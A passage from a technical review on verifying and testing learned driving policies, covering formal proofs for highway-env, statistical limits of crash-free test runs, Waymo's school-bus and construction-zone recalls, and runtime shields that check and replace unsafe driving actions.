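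Even if those 1,000 runs were independent, zero crashes would show with 95% confidence only that the true crash rate is at most 0.3%, and only for starts like those in the test. The verifier searched for failures everywhere inside the invariant, including starts that the simulator seldom or never produces.

### Crashes that came only from the time steps

Some of the crashes seemed to contradict the theorem that braking from inside the invariant always prevents a collision. In 181 of the drives in default traffic and 40 of those with a braking front car, the ego vehicle still crashed when the researchers replaced the network's decisions with emergency braking.

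The cause was how the simulator calculates motion. In the equations in Farama Foundation's *Kinematics*, position changes continuously with speed, and speed with acceleration. A simulator has to advance them in small steps, and highway-env uses Euler's method, which treats the rates of change as constant during each step. A braking car that keeps its initial speed throughout a step travels slightly too far.

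Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s and the front car at 20 m/s, their centres are 27.6 metres apart, and both brake at 5 m/s². This state barely satisfies the invariant, which requires more than 27.5 metres between the centres.

| Calculation | Ego vehicle stops after | Front car stops after | Final distance between centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 62.5 m | 40 m | 5.1 m |
| 100 steps per second | 62.625 m | 40.1 m | 5.075 m |
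| 10 steps per second | 63.75 m | 41 m | 4.85 m |

The cars are 5 metres long, so they collide only in the coarsest calculation. That calculation overestimates how far both cars travel, and the error is larger for the faster car, which eliminates the 10-centimetre margin between them.

Prebet and colleagues call these cases Euler crashes and found that they disappear with finer steps. Almost all the crashes caused by the network remained, so coarse steps explain very few of the failures in the table.

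### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on the safe distances, and small errors in the values used to calculate them change them considerably. In the example, the ego vehicle may idle at distances above 52.5 metres. The next table shows the distance it would need if one assumption were wrong.

| What differs from the assumption | Distance needed to idle |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.5 m |
| The front car drives at 19 m/s, but the sensor reports 20 m/s | 56.4 m |
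| The next decision comes after 1.5 seconds | 65 m |
| The front car brakes at 8 m/s² | 67.5 m |
| The ego vehicle brakes at only 4 m/s² | 68.1 m |

An engineer can allow for most of these errors by choosing more cautious constants, which lengthens the gaps. Sensor errors need an additional margin because the model treats the measured positions and speeds as exact.

The model also assumes that the ego vehicle always has the other car's position. With a top speed of 40 m/s and a view of 200 metres, this can fail. Suppose a stationary car is 203 metres ahead and the ego vehicle, which cannot detect it yet, holds 40 m/s for one more second. The distance is then 163 metres, but braking safely requires more than 165. A full guarantee would need a longer view, a lower top speed, or a rule that slows the ego vehicle when the road ahead looks empty.

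The researchers assumed that each car further ahead is faster than the one behind it. Without this assumption, a front car could hit another vehicle and stop much more abruptly than its brakes would allow. The assumption does not hold for a queue of cars closing in on one another, as at the end of a traffic jam.

The proof also assumes that the software around the network applies argmax correctly, sets the right acceleration and runs on time. Nenchev, Imrie, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, verify controllers directly in their code, which could supply some of the evidence for these assumptions. The dL proof uses exact real numbers, while a computer rounds them. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, address how to keep a guarantee over unlimited time when the controller runs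 with finite precision.

### Whether the model or the simulator was wrong

The formal model and highway-env differed in what the actions do, how hard cars brake, how other drivers behave and how cars move between time steps. The simulator also occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range. Prebet and colleagues call this the model-to-simulation gap, by analogy with the better-known gap between simulators and real roads. They conclude that highway-env in its present form is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks.

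Throughout the study they treated the model as correct and the simulator as faulty, a choice they question at the end. They could instead have kept the supplied policies and built a different model around the target-speed actions. They defend their choice on the grounds that the ABZ specification describes the actions as their model does, but add that other projects may have no such specification.

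For the case study, the specification settles whether the model or the simulator is right. For a real car, the answer depends on where they disagree. The model is right about time steps, because real cars move continuously. Only measurements on the actual car can show how hard it brakes and what its controller does with each action. The simulator's mild traffic may well be closer to an average journey than the model's worst case is, but other drivers do sometimes brake hard, so a safety proof has to include it. Training has to include it too, because the first network never learned to cope with hard braking.

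### Lane changes and later work

In their talk, Prebet and colleagues describe the case of two cars, with either one in front, as the core question even for several lanes. But their theorems cover only one other car at a time, and a lane change involves more. The ego vehicle needs enough distance to the cars ahead and behind in the new lane, and also in the old lane until it has left it. Because the rules for a car ahead and a car behind can conflict, a proof for several lanes would probably have to assume, as RSS does, that the rear driver brakes when necessary.

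Such proofs exist for cars without neural networks. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) proved in *Adaptive Cruise Control* that arbitrarily many cars on a street do not collide if they follow a given control model, even when new cars enter from on-ramps or other lanes. This result could serve as the control envelope for a lane-changing network, but someone would still have to translate it into conditions on five actions and check the network against them.

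That check would be harder than the one for a single lane, where the sideways positions and speeds are all zero. With several lanes these inputs vary as well. For a network with $N$ neurons and $I$ inputs, and a requirement made up of $M$ basic conditions, the worst-case running time of NCubeV's method grows like

$$2^{\,M + N + 2^I}.$$

In practice the method runs much faster than this, but the formula shows why additional inputs can cost more than additional neurons.

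Another obstacle is that people have to work out the distances by hand. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that finds them automatically for some systems. In its example, a train can accelerate or brake and must stop before a given point. The engineer leaves the condition for each action blank, and the method works out that braking is always safe and that accelerating is safe only if the train is far enough from the stopping point. The method also has to find the invariant, the set of states from which the train can stay safe forever.

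*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses language models for part of this work. The model receives a description of the system and the condition the system must maintain, and outputs a simple strategy in words, along with the assumptions behind it. A later step translates the strategy into formal constraints. For a lane change, the strategy could be to brake until the gap in the next lane is long enough and then move over, but a proof would still have to establish how long that gap must be.

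## Evidence from simulation and from cars in service

The highway proof covers a single lane. To find out how a learned policy changes lanes in dense traffic, engineers mostly have to let it drive in a simulator or on the road and count its failures.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a policy fails in a share $p$ of all drives. The chance that $n$ independent drives all go well is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves open is the $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

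$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 drives without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 333. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million failure-free drives.

Only drives in which the relevant situation arises count as tests of an action requirement. If a car is alongside on the left in just 50 of the 1,000 drives, and the policy never violates "never move left when a car is alongside", its failure rate in such drives could still be as high as 5.8%. The tester also has to log the selected actions, because a drive without a crash can still contain a violation, for example if the policy moved left and the other driver braked in time.

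The bound holds only for situations sampled from the same distribution as the test situations. The first network by Prebet and colleagues had no crashes in 1,000 runs in default traffic, yet a verifier found thousands of regions where it chose unsafe actions. In aircraft encounters, a backward search also found high-speed collisions that random simulations missed.

Reusing the test drives weakens the result too. If an engineer fixes the cause of each crash and then repeats the same 1,000 drives without a crash, this shows only that the fixes work on those drives. To estimate the failure rate, the engineer needs 1,000 new drives.

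### Highway policies tested with ProB

ProB is a program that runs and checks models written in B, a formal language built on set theory. *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) reprints a 2024 study by Vu, Jannik Dunkelau and Michael Leuschel that connected ProB to highway-env. In the study, a network chose among the usual five actions on a three-lane road, and ProB followed each drive and checked it against six requirements.

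The researchers trained one policy with the simulator's default rewards and another with twice the penalty for a crash and twice the reward for keeping right. They tested each with and without a shield that blocked actions when other cars were within fixed distances. They ran each of the four combinations 1,000 times, with each run lasting up to 60 seconds and the policy making one decision per second.

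| Policy | Drives without a crash | Drives that always kept the minimum distances |
|---|---|---|
| Default rewards | 45.4% | 6.4% |
| Default rewards, with shield | 91.8% | 49.2% |
| Doubled penalty | 78.5% | 41.6% |
| Doubled penalty, with shield | 97.4% | 70.5% |

The minimum distances were 2 metres sideways and 10 metres along the road. Even the best combination broke the minimum-distance rule without crashing in at least 27% of its drives. Because such near misses are more common than crashes, testers can use them to compare policies after far fewer drives.

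In every drive, all four combinations also passed a rule against braking or accelerating at more than 5 m/s². But the study calculated acceleration from the speeds at successive decisions, so the result covers only the average over each second. Under the simulator's control formula, lowering the target speed by 5 m/s commands an initial deceleration of 8.3 m/s², but the speed falls by only about 4 m/s in the first second, so the check would miss the harder braking within that second.

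Replays of the crashes that remained with the doubled penalty and the shield showed that almost all had the same cause. The policy selected SLOWER behind a car driving at less than 20 m/s, but its actions could not set a speed below 20 m/s. One crash in the 1,000 drives instead occurred when two cars moved into the centre lane from opposite sides at the same moment.

With the minimum speed lowered to 19 m/s, the ego vehicle sometimes drove more slowly than the other vehicles, which pulled away and left it to finish the drive on an empty road. These drives had no crashes, but they don't show how the policy handles traffic.

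ProB can also replay a recorded crash with the shield switched on. In one example, the policy moved into the centre lane at high speed and hit the car ahead. With the shield on, ProB could not repeat the drive because the shield blocked the lane change. The replay shows that this exact sequence can no longer happen, but not what the policy would have done instead, so the researchers reran the random drives after each change to the shield.

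### Telling two good results apart

In a later chapter, Vu retrained both policies with target speeds from 0 to 40 m/s and a larger reward for speed. He compared the old shield with one that Leuschel built from the RSS distance. He also added a third policy, trained to drive badly with rewards for speed, lane changes and collisions.

| Drives without a crash | No shield | Fixed distances | RSS distances |
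|---|---|---|---|
| Default penalty | 93.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Doubled penalty | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Trained to drive badly | 0.5% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

The first two rows can't show which shield is better. One crash in 1,000 drives is compatible with a true crash rate of up to 0.47%, and no crashes with a rate of up to 0.30%, so the difference could easily be chance. The results for the badly behaved policy do show which is better, because that policy keeps steering into situations where the shield matters.

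The perfect score is also weak evidence of safety, because the 1,000 drives with the default penalty and the RSS shield covered only about 1,250 kilometres in total. If crashes are equally likely everywhere along the way, driving that distance without a crash is still consistent with a rate of one crash every 415 kilometres.

These drives also didn't test high speeds much. The policy averaged 20.8 m/s, although it could have chosen 40 m/s. The policy trained to drive badly did reach 40 m/s, and most of its remaining crashes happened at that speed, where its braking distance was longer than its view of the road ahead.

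### Disturbances and the Stark tool

A test can also measure how much worse a car drives when something goes wrong, such as a sensor error. Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025), in *On The Road Again (Safely)*, did this for the ABZ case study with Stark, a tool for modelling systems under uncertainty. They modelled one car as the agent under test and the other traffic as its environment, and analysed several versions of the highway.

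The method compares two sets of simulations, one normal and one with a disturbance. At each time step, Stark calculates a distance between the two sets' distributions of outcomes. A requirement written in Stark's logic, RobTL, can limit this distance over a period of time. For example, an engineer might require that a brief error in the measured gap raise the share of collisions by no more than one percentage point over the next 20 seconds. Because the distributions come from samples, the result is a statistical estimate.

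A small distance means that the disturbance changes little, but the car may still be unsafe. A car that crashes in 5% of drives both with and without the sensor error would satisfy the example requirement, so the engineer also needs a limit on the crash rate.

The car Betancourt and Castiglioni analysed follows a controller written in Stark. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, they discuss a second logic, DisTL, which states requirements directly on the distribution of outcomes. DisTL could express the missing limit, for example "at most 0.1% of drives have ended in a collision after 60 seconds".

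### Searching for failures

Random drives consist mostly of situations the policy handles well. Falsification searches for failures instead. For whole drives, this means finding starting conditions and a sequence of inputs that make the drive violate a property written in temporal logic (*Falsification Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*).

To guide the search, the software needs a measure of how close each drive came to a violation. For the rule "always keep 10 metres from the car ahead", this can be the smallest gap during the drive, in metres, minus 10. A drive whose smallest gap was 14 metres scores 4, and one whose smallest gap was 8 metres scores −2 and is a counterexample. An optimisation program can then adjust when and how hard the front car brakes until the score drops below zero.

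Reinforcement learning can also be used to search for driving failures, as Chang, Vargas and colleagues do in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*. *Falsification Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* feeds the failures it finds back into training and tests this method on a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control. The method takes its target from the temporal-logic property, so nobody has to design a separate reward for the adversary.

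The search needs limits on what the other cars may do. Without them, it will find cases where a nearby car swerves into the ego vehicle from a metre away, which no policy could avoid. The limits in RSS are one option. Replaying each failure with emergency braking, as Prebet and colleagues did, also helps to separate the policy's mistakes from unavoidable collisions.

The number of failures found is weak evidence of how often the car will fail, because the search deliberately picks unusual traffic. Two other methods also concentrate on rare events but can still estimate the failure rate.

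Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If the car in front makes an emergency stop in one real drive in 10,000, the tester can simulate this in every second drive and count each resulting crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. Any error in the one-in-10,000 figure carries over into the estimate.

Splitting works in stages instead:

1. Simulate 1,000 drives and keep the 100 that came closest to a violation.
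2. Restart copies of these from the moment they came that close, and let the traffic develop differently each time.
3. Again keep the closest tenth, and repeat until the drives reach a violation.

If the method takes six stages, with a probability of 0.1 at each, the estimated probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. Under ideal conditions, the 6,000 drives give a typical error of about 23%. Random sampling would need more than 18 million drives to match that. The method works less well if the score is a poor guide to danger, for example when a car drifts towards a neighbouring vehicle but the score measures only the gap ahead.

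*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applied splitting to a lane change on an interstate, with requirements based on real traffic rules. The software stores parts of the score to avoid recalculating them for every copy of a drive. The estimates were better than those from random sampling and importance sampling, and took fewer simulations.

### Agreement with human drivers

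Testing the network on recorded human driving seems cheaper. The engineer runs the network on each recorded situation and counts how often it selects the action the driver took. The network never controls the car, so this test checks each decision separately.

High agreement with the driver can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the driver braked in 20 of 1,000 recorded decisions and kept the speed in the rest. A policy that always selects IDLE agrees with the driver 98% of the time but never brakes. Another policy might agree less often because it starts every manoeuvre a second earlier than the driver did, and it could still be safe.

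The policy's mistakes also have no effect on later situations in the recording. If the policy wrongly selects FASTER, the next recorded situation still shows the gap that the human driver kept. In a real drive the gap would shrink, and the policy would soon face situations that no recording contains.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues compared models' errors on recorded data with their driving in a simulator and found that two models with identical errors could drive very differently. Choosing the recordings and the error measure more carefully made the errors a better guide to how a model would drive.

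Offline tests have since improved by scoring the likely consequences of a plan instead of only its similarity to what the human driver did. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues report that the best earlier test of this kind accounted for about 70% of the variation in closed-loop scores between planners, while their method accounts for 80%. Their method adds artificial camera views from positions slightly off the recorded path to test whether a planner can recover from an error. This is good enough to discard weak planners early, but two planners with similar offline scores can still perform differently on the road.

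An engineer can use recordings more directly to check an action requirement, by selecting every moment with a car alongside and counting how often the policy chooses to move left, whatever the human driver did. The result covers only situations that human drivers got into.

### School buses

Driverless taxis provide a public test of requirements about single actions. Waymo's cars have the most detailed public record. However, the company does not publish action scores, and a planner of this kind need not choose from a short list of actions. The records therefore show how the cars behave but can't be used to confirm or refute a score comparison.

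US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until it has finished loading. On 17 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around such a bus. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), estimated that 2,000 vehicles used the same software.

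Waymo gave its explanation in the recall notice it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars slowed down or stopped for the bus, but some then moved off too early. The software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In these cases it calculated that the car might be in the bus's way and prioritized clearing the way over staying put.

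The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem, which began with a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. A requirement that held in one version failed in the next because a different component had changed. Proofs and tests of a policy's actions therefore have to be redone when anything that feeds into the decision changes.

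Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

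An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how the car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, but the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past. If software treats such an answer as fact, it can follow the rule "stay stopped while the signals are active" and still pass the bus, and checking the action against the software's inputs would not reveal the error.

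By late January, Austin had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta nine (Education Week, 2026). On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, as quoted in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

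None of these figures is a violation rate, because the documents do not include the number of stopped buses the cars met. Citations also undercount violations. Waymo discovered the earliest known case, on 22 September 2025, through its own monitoring, and the police never issued a citation for it. Austin could document so many incidents because its buses have cameras, which most other places on a car's route lack. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

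### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into closed sections of freeway. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 units of its software for this reason (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already imposed a restriction after incidents on 18 May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps.

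Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the problem recurred. According to the DMV, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November 2026 the DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety and barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

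The order covers only California, and Waymo extended the pause to other states on its own. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The pause was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

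Checking a learned policy against the requirement "never enter a closed lane" would first need a reliable input for whether a lane is closed, and a closure can consist of cones, signs, parked lorries or a police car weaving across the road. The public accounts don't establish whether the software failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and drove on, two faults that need different repairs.

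### Rule violations beside the crash record

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall in December 2025, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

This record is compatible with the violations because stopped school buses and closed lanes make up a tiny part of all driving. If a situation accounts for 0.01% of miles and its crash risk is 100 times the average elsewhere, it raises the overall crash rate by only about 1%, which is far too little to notice. To learn whether a car obeys a rule in a rare situation, a regulator has to count encounters with that situation.

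How driverless cars compare with human drivers also depends on the standard used. Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, and five of them were ordinary passenger cars. A driverless car could pass stopped buses less often than people do and still break a law that allows no exceptions. In a recall, NHTSA must determine whether a defect exists and whether the repair worked, and it cannot do so from a favourable average.

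The absence of collisions at school buses is also weak evidence. If the 12 cited passes were the only ones, and each was an independent trial, zero collisions would still be consistent with a collision rate of up to 22% per pass. Any uncited passes would lower that limit, but nobody has published how many there were.

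## Checking and replacing actions while the car drives

Software in the car can check each action just before the car carries it out and replace it if it is unsafe. Counting failures in simulation or on the road reveals a bad action only afterward. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons to check actions during the drive. The check only has to deal with the present situation, while verifying a policy in advance means covering every traffic situation the car could meet. It also works for any network, so engineers don't have to repeat the work whenever training changes the policy, as they do with advance verification.

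### Fixed fallbacks and ranked alternatives

Software that checks and replaces actions is called a shield. The simplest kind is a monitor, which tests the selected action and substitutes a fixed fallback, such as braking, if the action fails. Ford's 2019 highway policy, by Nageshrao and colleagues, had an early monitor. The software replaced the network's choice of speed with a safe action when the time to collision was too short and the ego vehicle was faster than the car ahead. It also stored new violations so the network could learn from them later.

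A ranking shield tries the network's other actions before it gives up on them. If $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions that pass the check in situation $s$, the shield selects the one with the highest score:

$$\pi_{\text{shield}}(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a).$$

Take the single-lane example from the highway proof, with the ego vehicle at 25 m/s and the car ahead at 20 m/s. Idling is safe above 52.5 metres and accelerating above 82.5 metres. The two designs then treat the same made-up scores as follows:

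| Distance | Scores for brake, idle, accelerate | Network selects | Monitor | Ranking shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 1, 2, 3 | Accelerate | Accelerate | Accelerate |
| 60 m | 1, 2, 3 | Accelerate | Brake | Idle |
| 60 m | 2, 1, 3 | Accelerate | Brake | Brake |
| 40 m | 1, 2, 3 | Accelerate | Brake | Brake |

The scores only rank the actions here, and safety depends on the check. If accelerate scored 3,000 instead of 3, the check would still prevent the car from accelerating at 60 metres.

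*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shields that correct the network's choice from shields that remove unsafe actions before the network chooses. If the policy always picks the highest-scoring action, removing unsafe actions first gives the same result as going down the ranking to the first safe action. The difference matters more in training. If a shield replaces accelerate with brake and the training program credits the reward to accelerate, the network learns to associate accelerating with the reward for braking. The program should therefore credit the action that the car carried out.

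### The 2025 highway comparison

Prebet and colleagues used both designs to safeguard their first network, which had crashed in almost every drive where the vehicle ahead made an emergency stop. They repeated that 1,000-drive test with each design, checking actions against the minimum distances given in their proof.

| | Bare network | Monitor | Ranking shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives with a crash | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
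| Average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Share of steps in which the car idled | Not reported | 0% | 6.3% |

The monitor either passes the network's choice or brakes, so the car could idle only if the network ranked idle first. With the ranking shield, the car also idled when the network preferred to accelerate but the distance was long enough for idling but not for accelerating. This extra option did not raise the reward in the test, perhaps because a car following one that makes an emergency stop soon has to brake anyway.

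The theorem is stronger evidence than these drives because it covers every drive in which the modelled car starts inside the invariant and brakes whenever an action fails the check. The drives test whether the simulated car is close enough to the modelled one. The researchers used a Python version of the monitor, without the verified translation into machine code that the VeriPhy method normally includes, so the drives do not test the finished software.

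### Online model checking

The shield by Tran and colleagues, described on FOMAAD's project page, also goes down the ranking, but it searches possible futures instead of comparing the distance with a formula. In each cycle it works as follows:

1. The network ranks its actions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. The shield updates a formal model with the current positions and speeds of all observed vehicles.
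3. Starting with the top-ranked action, a model checker searches for a future in which the time to collision with any vehicle falls below 2 seconds.
4. The car carries out the first action for which the search finds no such future.

The search starts from the current situation and stops after a short time, so it covers far fewer states than a proof for the whole highway. The researchers tested the shield with several policies on one-lane and three-lane roads. They report that it prevented collisions and reduced efficiency only slightly, judging efficiency by the distance travelled and by how often the shield approved speeding up and moving right. The project page gives no figures for crashes, distance or computing time, so the size of these effects can't be compared with those in other studies.

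The researchers limit the search because they consider it enough to ensure safety until the next cycle, but this works only if a safe action will still exist then. Suppose a car in a single lane drives at 24 m/s, 73 metres from a stationary vehicle, and selects IDLE for one second. The gap shrinks to 49 metres and the time to collision to 2.04 seconds, so IDLE passes a search that ends there. But the car needs 57.6 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s², so a crash is now unavoidable. If it had braked at 73 metres, it would have stopped 15.4 metres from the vehicle.

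The shield could avoid this by searching until the car has stopped, or by requiring enough distance to stop at the end of each cycle, as the highway proof does. Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Laurent (2025) note that most methods for analysing actions during operation guarantee safety only for a limited time ahead.

### The Asmeta enforcer

Bombarda and colleagues use fixed rules that can replace safe actions as well as unsafe ones, because they also want the car to make progress and keep right. They wrote the rules in Asmeta, a set of tools for describing software as states and updates. On a three-lane road the rules apply in this order:

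1. If the lane to the right is free, select LANE_RIGHT.
2. Otherwise, if the gap ahead is no longer than the RSS distance, select SLOWER.
3. If the gap is much longer than the RSS distance, for example by 70%, select FASTER.
4. In all other cases, keep the network's action.

For the single-lane rules, a model checker proved statements such as "if the gap is no longer than the RSS distance, the next action is SLOWER". These proofs show that the rules produce the intended action, but not that the car avoids a collision.

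They then tested the rules with ordinary policies and with policies trained to seek collisions. Each set-up had 50 runs of up to 100 seconds. These are the results at one decision per second, without and with the rules:

| Road and policy | Crashes in 50 runs | Average distance | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, ordinary | 0 → 0 | 0.97 → 1.44 km | 40% |
| One lane, seeks collisions | 50 → 0 | 0.08 → 1.47 km | 51% |
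| Three lanes, ordinary | 4 → 0 | 1.97 → 2.01 km | 49% |
| Three lanes, seeks collisions | 50 → 1 | 0.35 → 1.97 km | 50% |

Across all set-ups, including those with two decisions per second, the car crashed 210 times in 400 runs without the rules and once in 800 runs with them. The rules changed around half of the decisions in most of these tests, so the good results depend as much on the rules as on the networks.

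The one crash happened because the policy observes only the four closest vehicles ahead. Cars in other lanes filled those four places, so the policy couldn't observe the nearest car in the ego vehicle's own lane until the ego vehicle had overtaken one of them. At one decision per second, the ego vehicle then reacted too late. At two decisions per second, there were no crashes in 100 runs. That is weak evidence that the problem is gone, because a policy with a 2% crash rate would still complete 100 runs without a crash about 13% of the time.

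On average, the rules added at most 6.07 seconds of computing time to a 100-second run. The car made two decisions per second, so the rules added at most about 0.03 seconds to each decision on average, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 0.75 metres. For a real car, the slowest check matters more than the average one, because the RSS distance assumes that the car reacts within a fixed time.

The study used the supplied ABZ policies, in which the SLOWER action lowers a target speed instead of braking the car directly. This action usually slows the car, but it can speed the car up when the old target is well above the actual speed.

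### A lane that is free only ahead

The rule that moves the car right ignores vehicles behind. If the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and a car 10 metres behind it in the right lane drives at 25 m/s, the rule selects LANE_RIGHT, even though the rear car would need a gap of 77.5 metres under the RSS values used earlier.

This makes the rule more dangerous than having no check. If the network selects IDLE because it has learned to stay in its lane, the enforcer overrides that choice and steers the car into the gap.

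The crash counts don't show how often this would cause a collision, because the other cars in highway-env adjust their speed to the car ahead. A car behind may therefore brake in time when the ego vehicle moves in front of it. Testing the rule properly would require runs in which a fast car approaches from behind in the right lane and does not brake.

To fix the rule, the engineer would have to include vehicles behind the car in the observations and require a safe distance from them. The car would then move right less often. Even the existing rule reduced the ordinary policy's average distance in the right-most lane from 1.79 to 1.34 km, because the policy had already learned to keep right and the enforcer moved right only when the lane ahead was completely empty.

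### Lane changes checked against every reachable position

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, do include the cars behind. Their network chooses between changing left, changing right and continuing in its lane. Before each choice, the shield tests all three:

1. It calculates every position that each surrounding vehicle could reach within the next few seconds, given physical limits and traffic rules such as the ban on reversing on a highway.
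2. It plans possible paths for the ego vehicle, with 2 seconds for a lane change, and adds full braking to the end of each path.
3. It rejects an action if the ego vehicle could overlap with any of the reachable positions on every available path.
4. It lets the network choose among the remaining actions.

The added braking, which the car never follows, is meant to ensure that each manoeuvre ends in a situation from which the car can stay safe. A check that stopped at the next cycle would not ensure this.

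If no action passes, a cruise control takes over and keeps the car in its lane. The researchers had proved separately that this controller keeps a safe distance indefinitely. This proof distinguishes the fail-safe manoeuvre from a simple rule to brake.

The policies were trained and tested on recordings of German highways. In each test, the policy replaced one recorded car and had to drive from that car's starting point to where it ended up about 12 seconds later. The tests compared networks with and without a memory of earlier observations.

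| Network | Training and test | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | Without shield | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| With memory | With shield | 0% | 87.5% |
| Without memory | Without shield | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Without memory | With shield | 0% | 75.4% |

The recorded cars could not react to the ego vehicle, so the researchers left out collisions it did not cause, such as another car running into its rear. A zero in the table means the ego vehicle caused no collision.

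The policies that had trained with the shield collided in 23% and 27% of the tests when it was removed. They had never encountered a dangerous situation in training and had not learned to avoid one. Policies that trained without the shield and received it only for the test had no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of cases.

Training with the shield also took about 16 times as long. It needed a third as many steps, but each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112 because the program had to plan and check paths for every action.

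### Shields computed before the drive

Much of this work can also be done in advance. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that starts with a list of collision states and repeatedly adds every state from which other drivers could force the car into a listed state, whatever the car does. The shield permits only actions that keep the car out of the listed states. During the drive, it looks up the current state.

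*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes such a shield for highway-env, requiring the car to keep a minimum distance of 20 metres for an unlimited time. The computation took 0.1 seconds for two lanes at a fixed speed and 50 seconds for three lanes with changing speeds. Training decision trees to explain the shield's decisions took between 1.3 and 17.4 seconds. An engineer can read such a tree and notice, for example, that it never checks for a car behind.

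A shield that forbids all risk may leave the car with nothing to do, so some shields allow an action if the probability of a later collision stays below a limit. This limit does not apply to the whole drive. Suppose the shield permits a 10% risk over the next four decisions, and one of the available actions carries a 10% risk each time while another carries none. The shield permits the risky action at every decision, because the car could still choose the safe one from then on. A policy that takes the risk all four times crashes with probability

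$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%.$$

Könighofer and colleagues discuss stricter shields that count risks already taken, but these are harder to compute and tend to be overcautious.

### Situations with no safe action

A shield cannot choose a safe action when none exists. In the single-lane example, suppose another car cuts in and its centre is only 20 metres ahead. Even braking needs more than 27.5 metres, so no action passes. Braking is still the best choice. If the other car keeps its speed, the ego vehicle matches it after one second and the gap shrinks by only 2.5 metres, but if the other car brakes fully, they collide.

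The ranking shield that Prebet and colleagues used is active only inside the invariant, where a safe action exists. Outside it, the car takes the action the network chose, even if that is to accelerate. The simulator sometimes produced speeds slightly outside the permitted range, so the researchers had to widen the limits to keep the shield from switching off.

Engineers can look for some of these gaps before the drive. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) check whether the requirements always leave the shield an action to choose, and revise them if not. This finds contradictory rules, but it cannot prevent another driver from cutting in. Engineers have to specify a last resort for that case, such as full braking or the action with the lowest risk.

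### Errors in what the car observes

A shield checks actions using sensor data, so if the sensors miss a car alongside on the left, LANE_LEFT passes the check and the vehicle steers into the other car. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the system out of states marked as collisions but can't ensure that the vision system classifies objects correctly.

Most of these studies leave out sensor errors. For example, the 2026 highway study by Yan and colleagues uses safe distances to decide which of up to 11 networks drives the car, but takes every vehicle's position and speed directly from the simulator. Its results therefore show how the system drives with perfect information.

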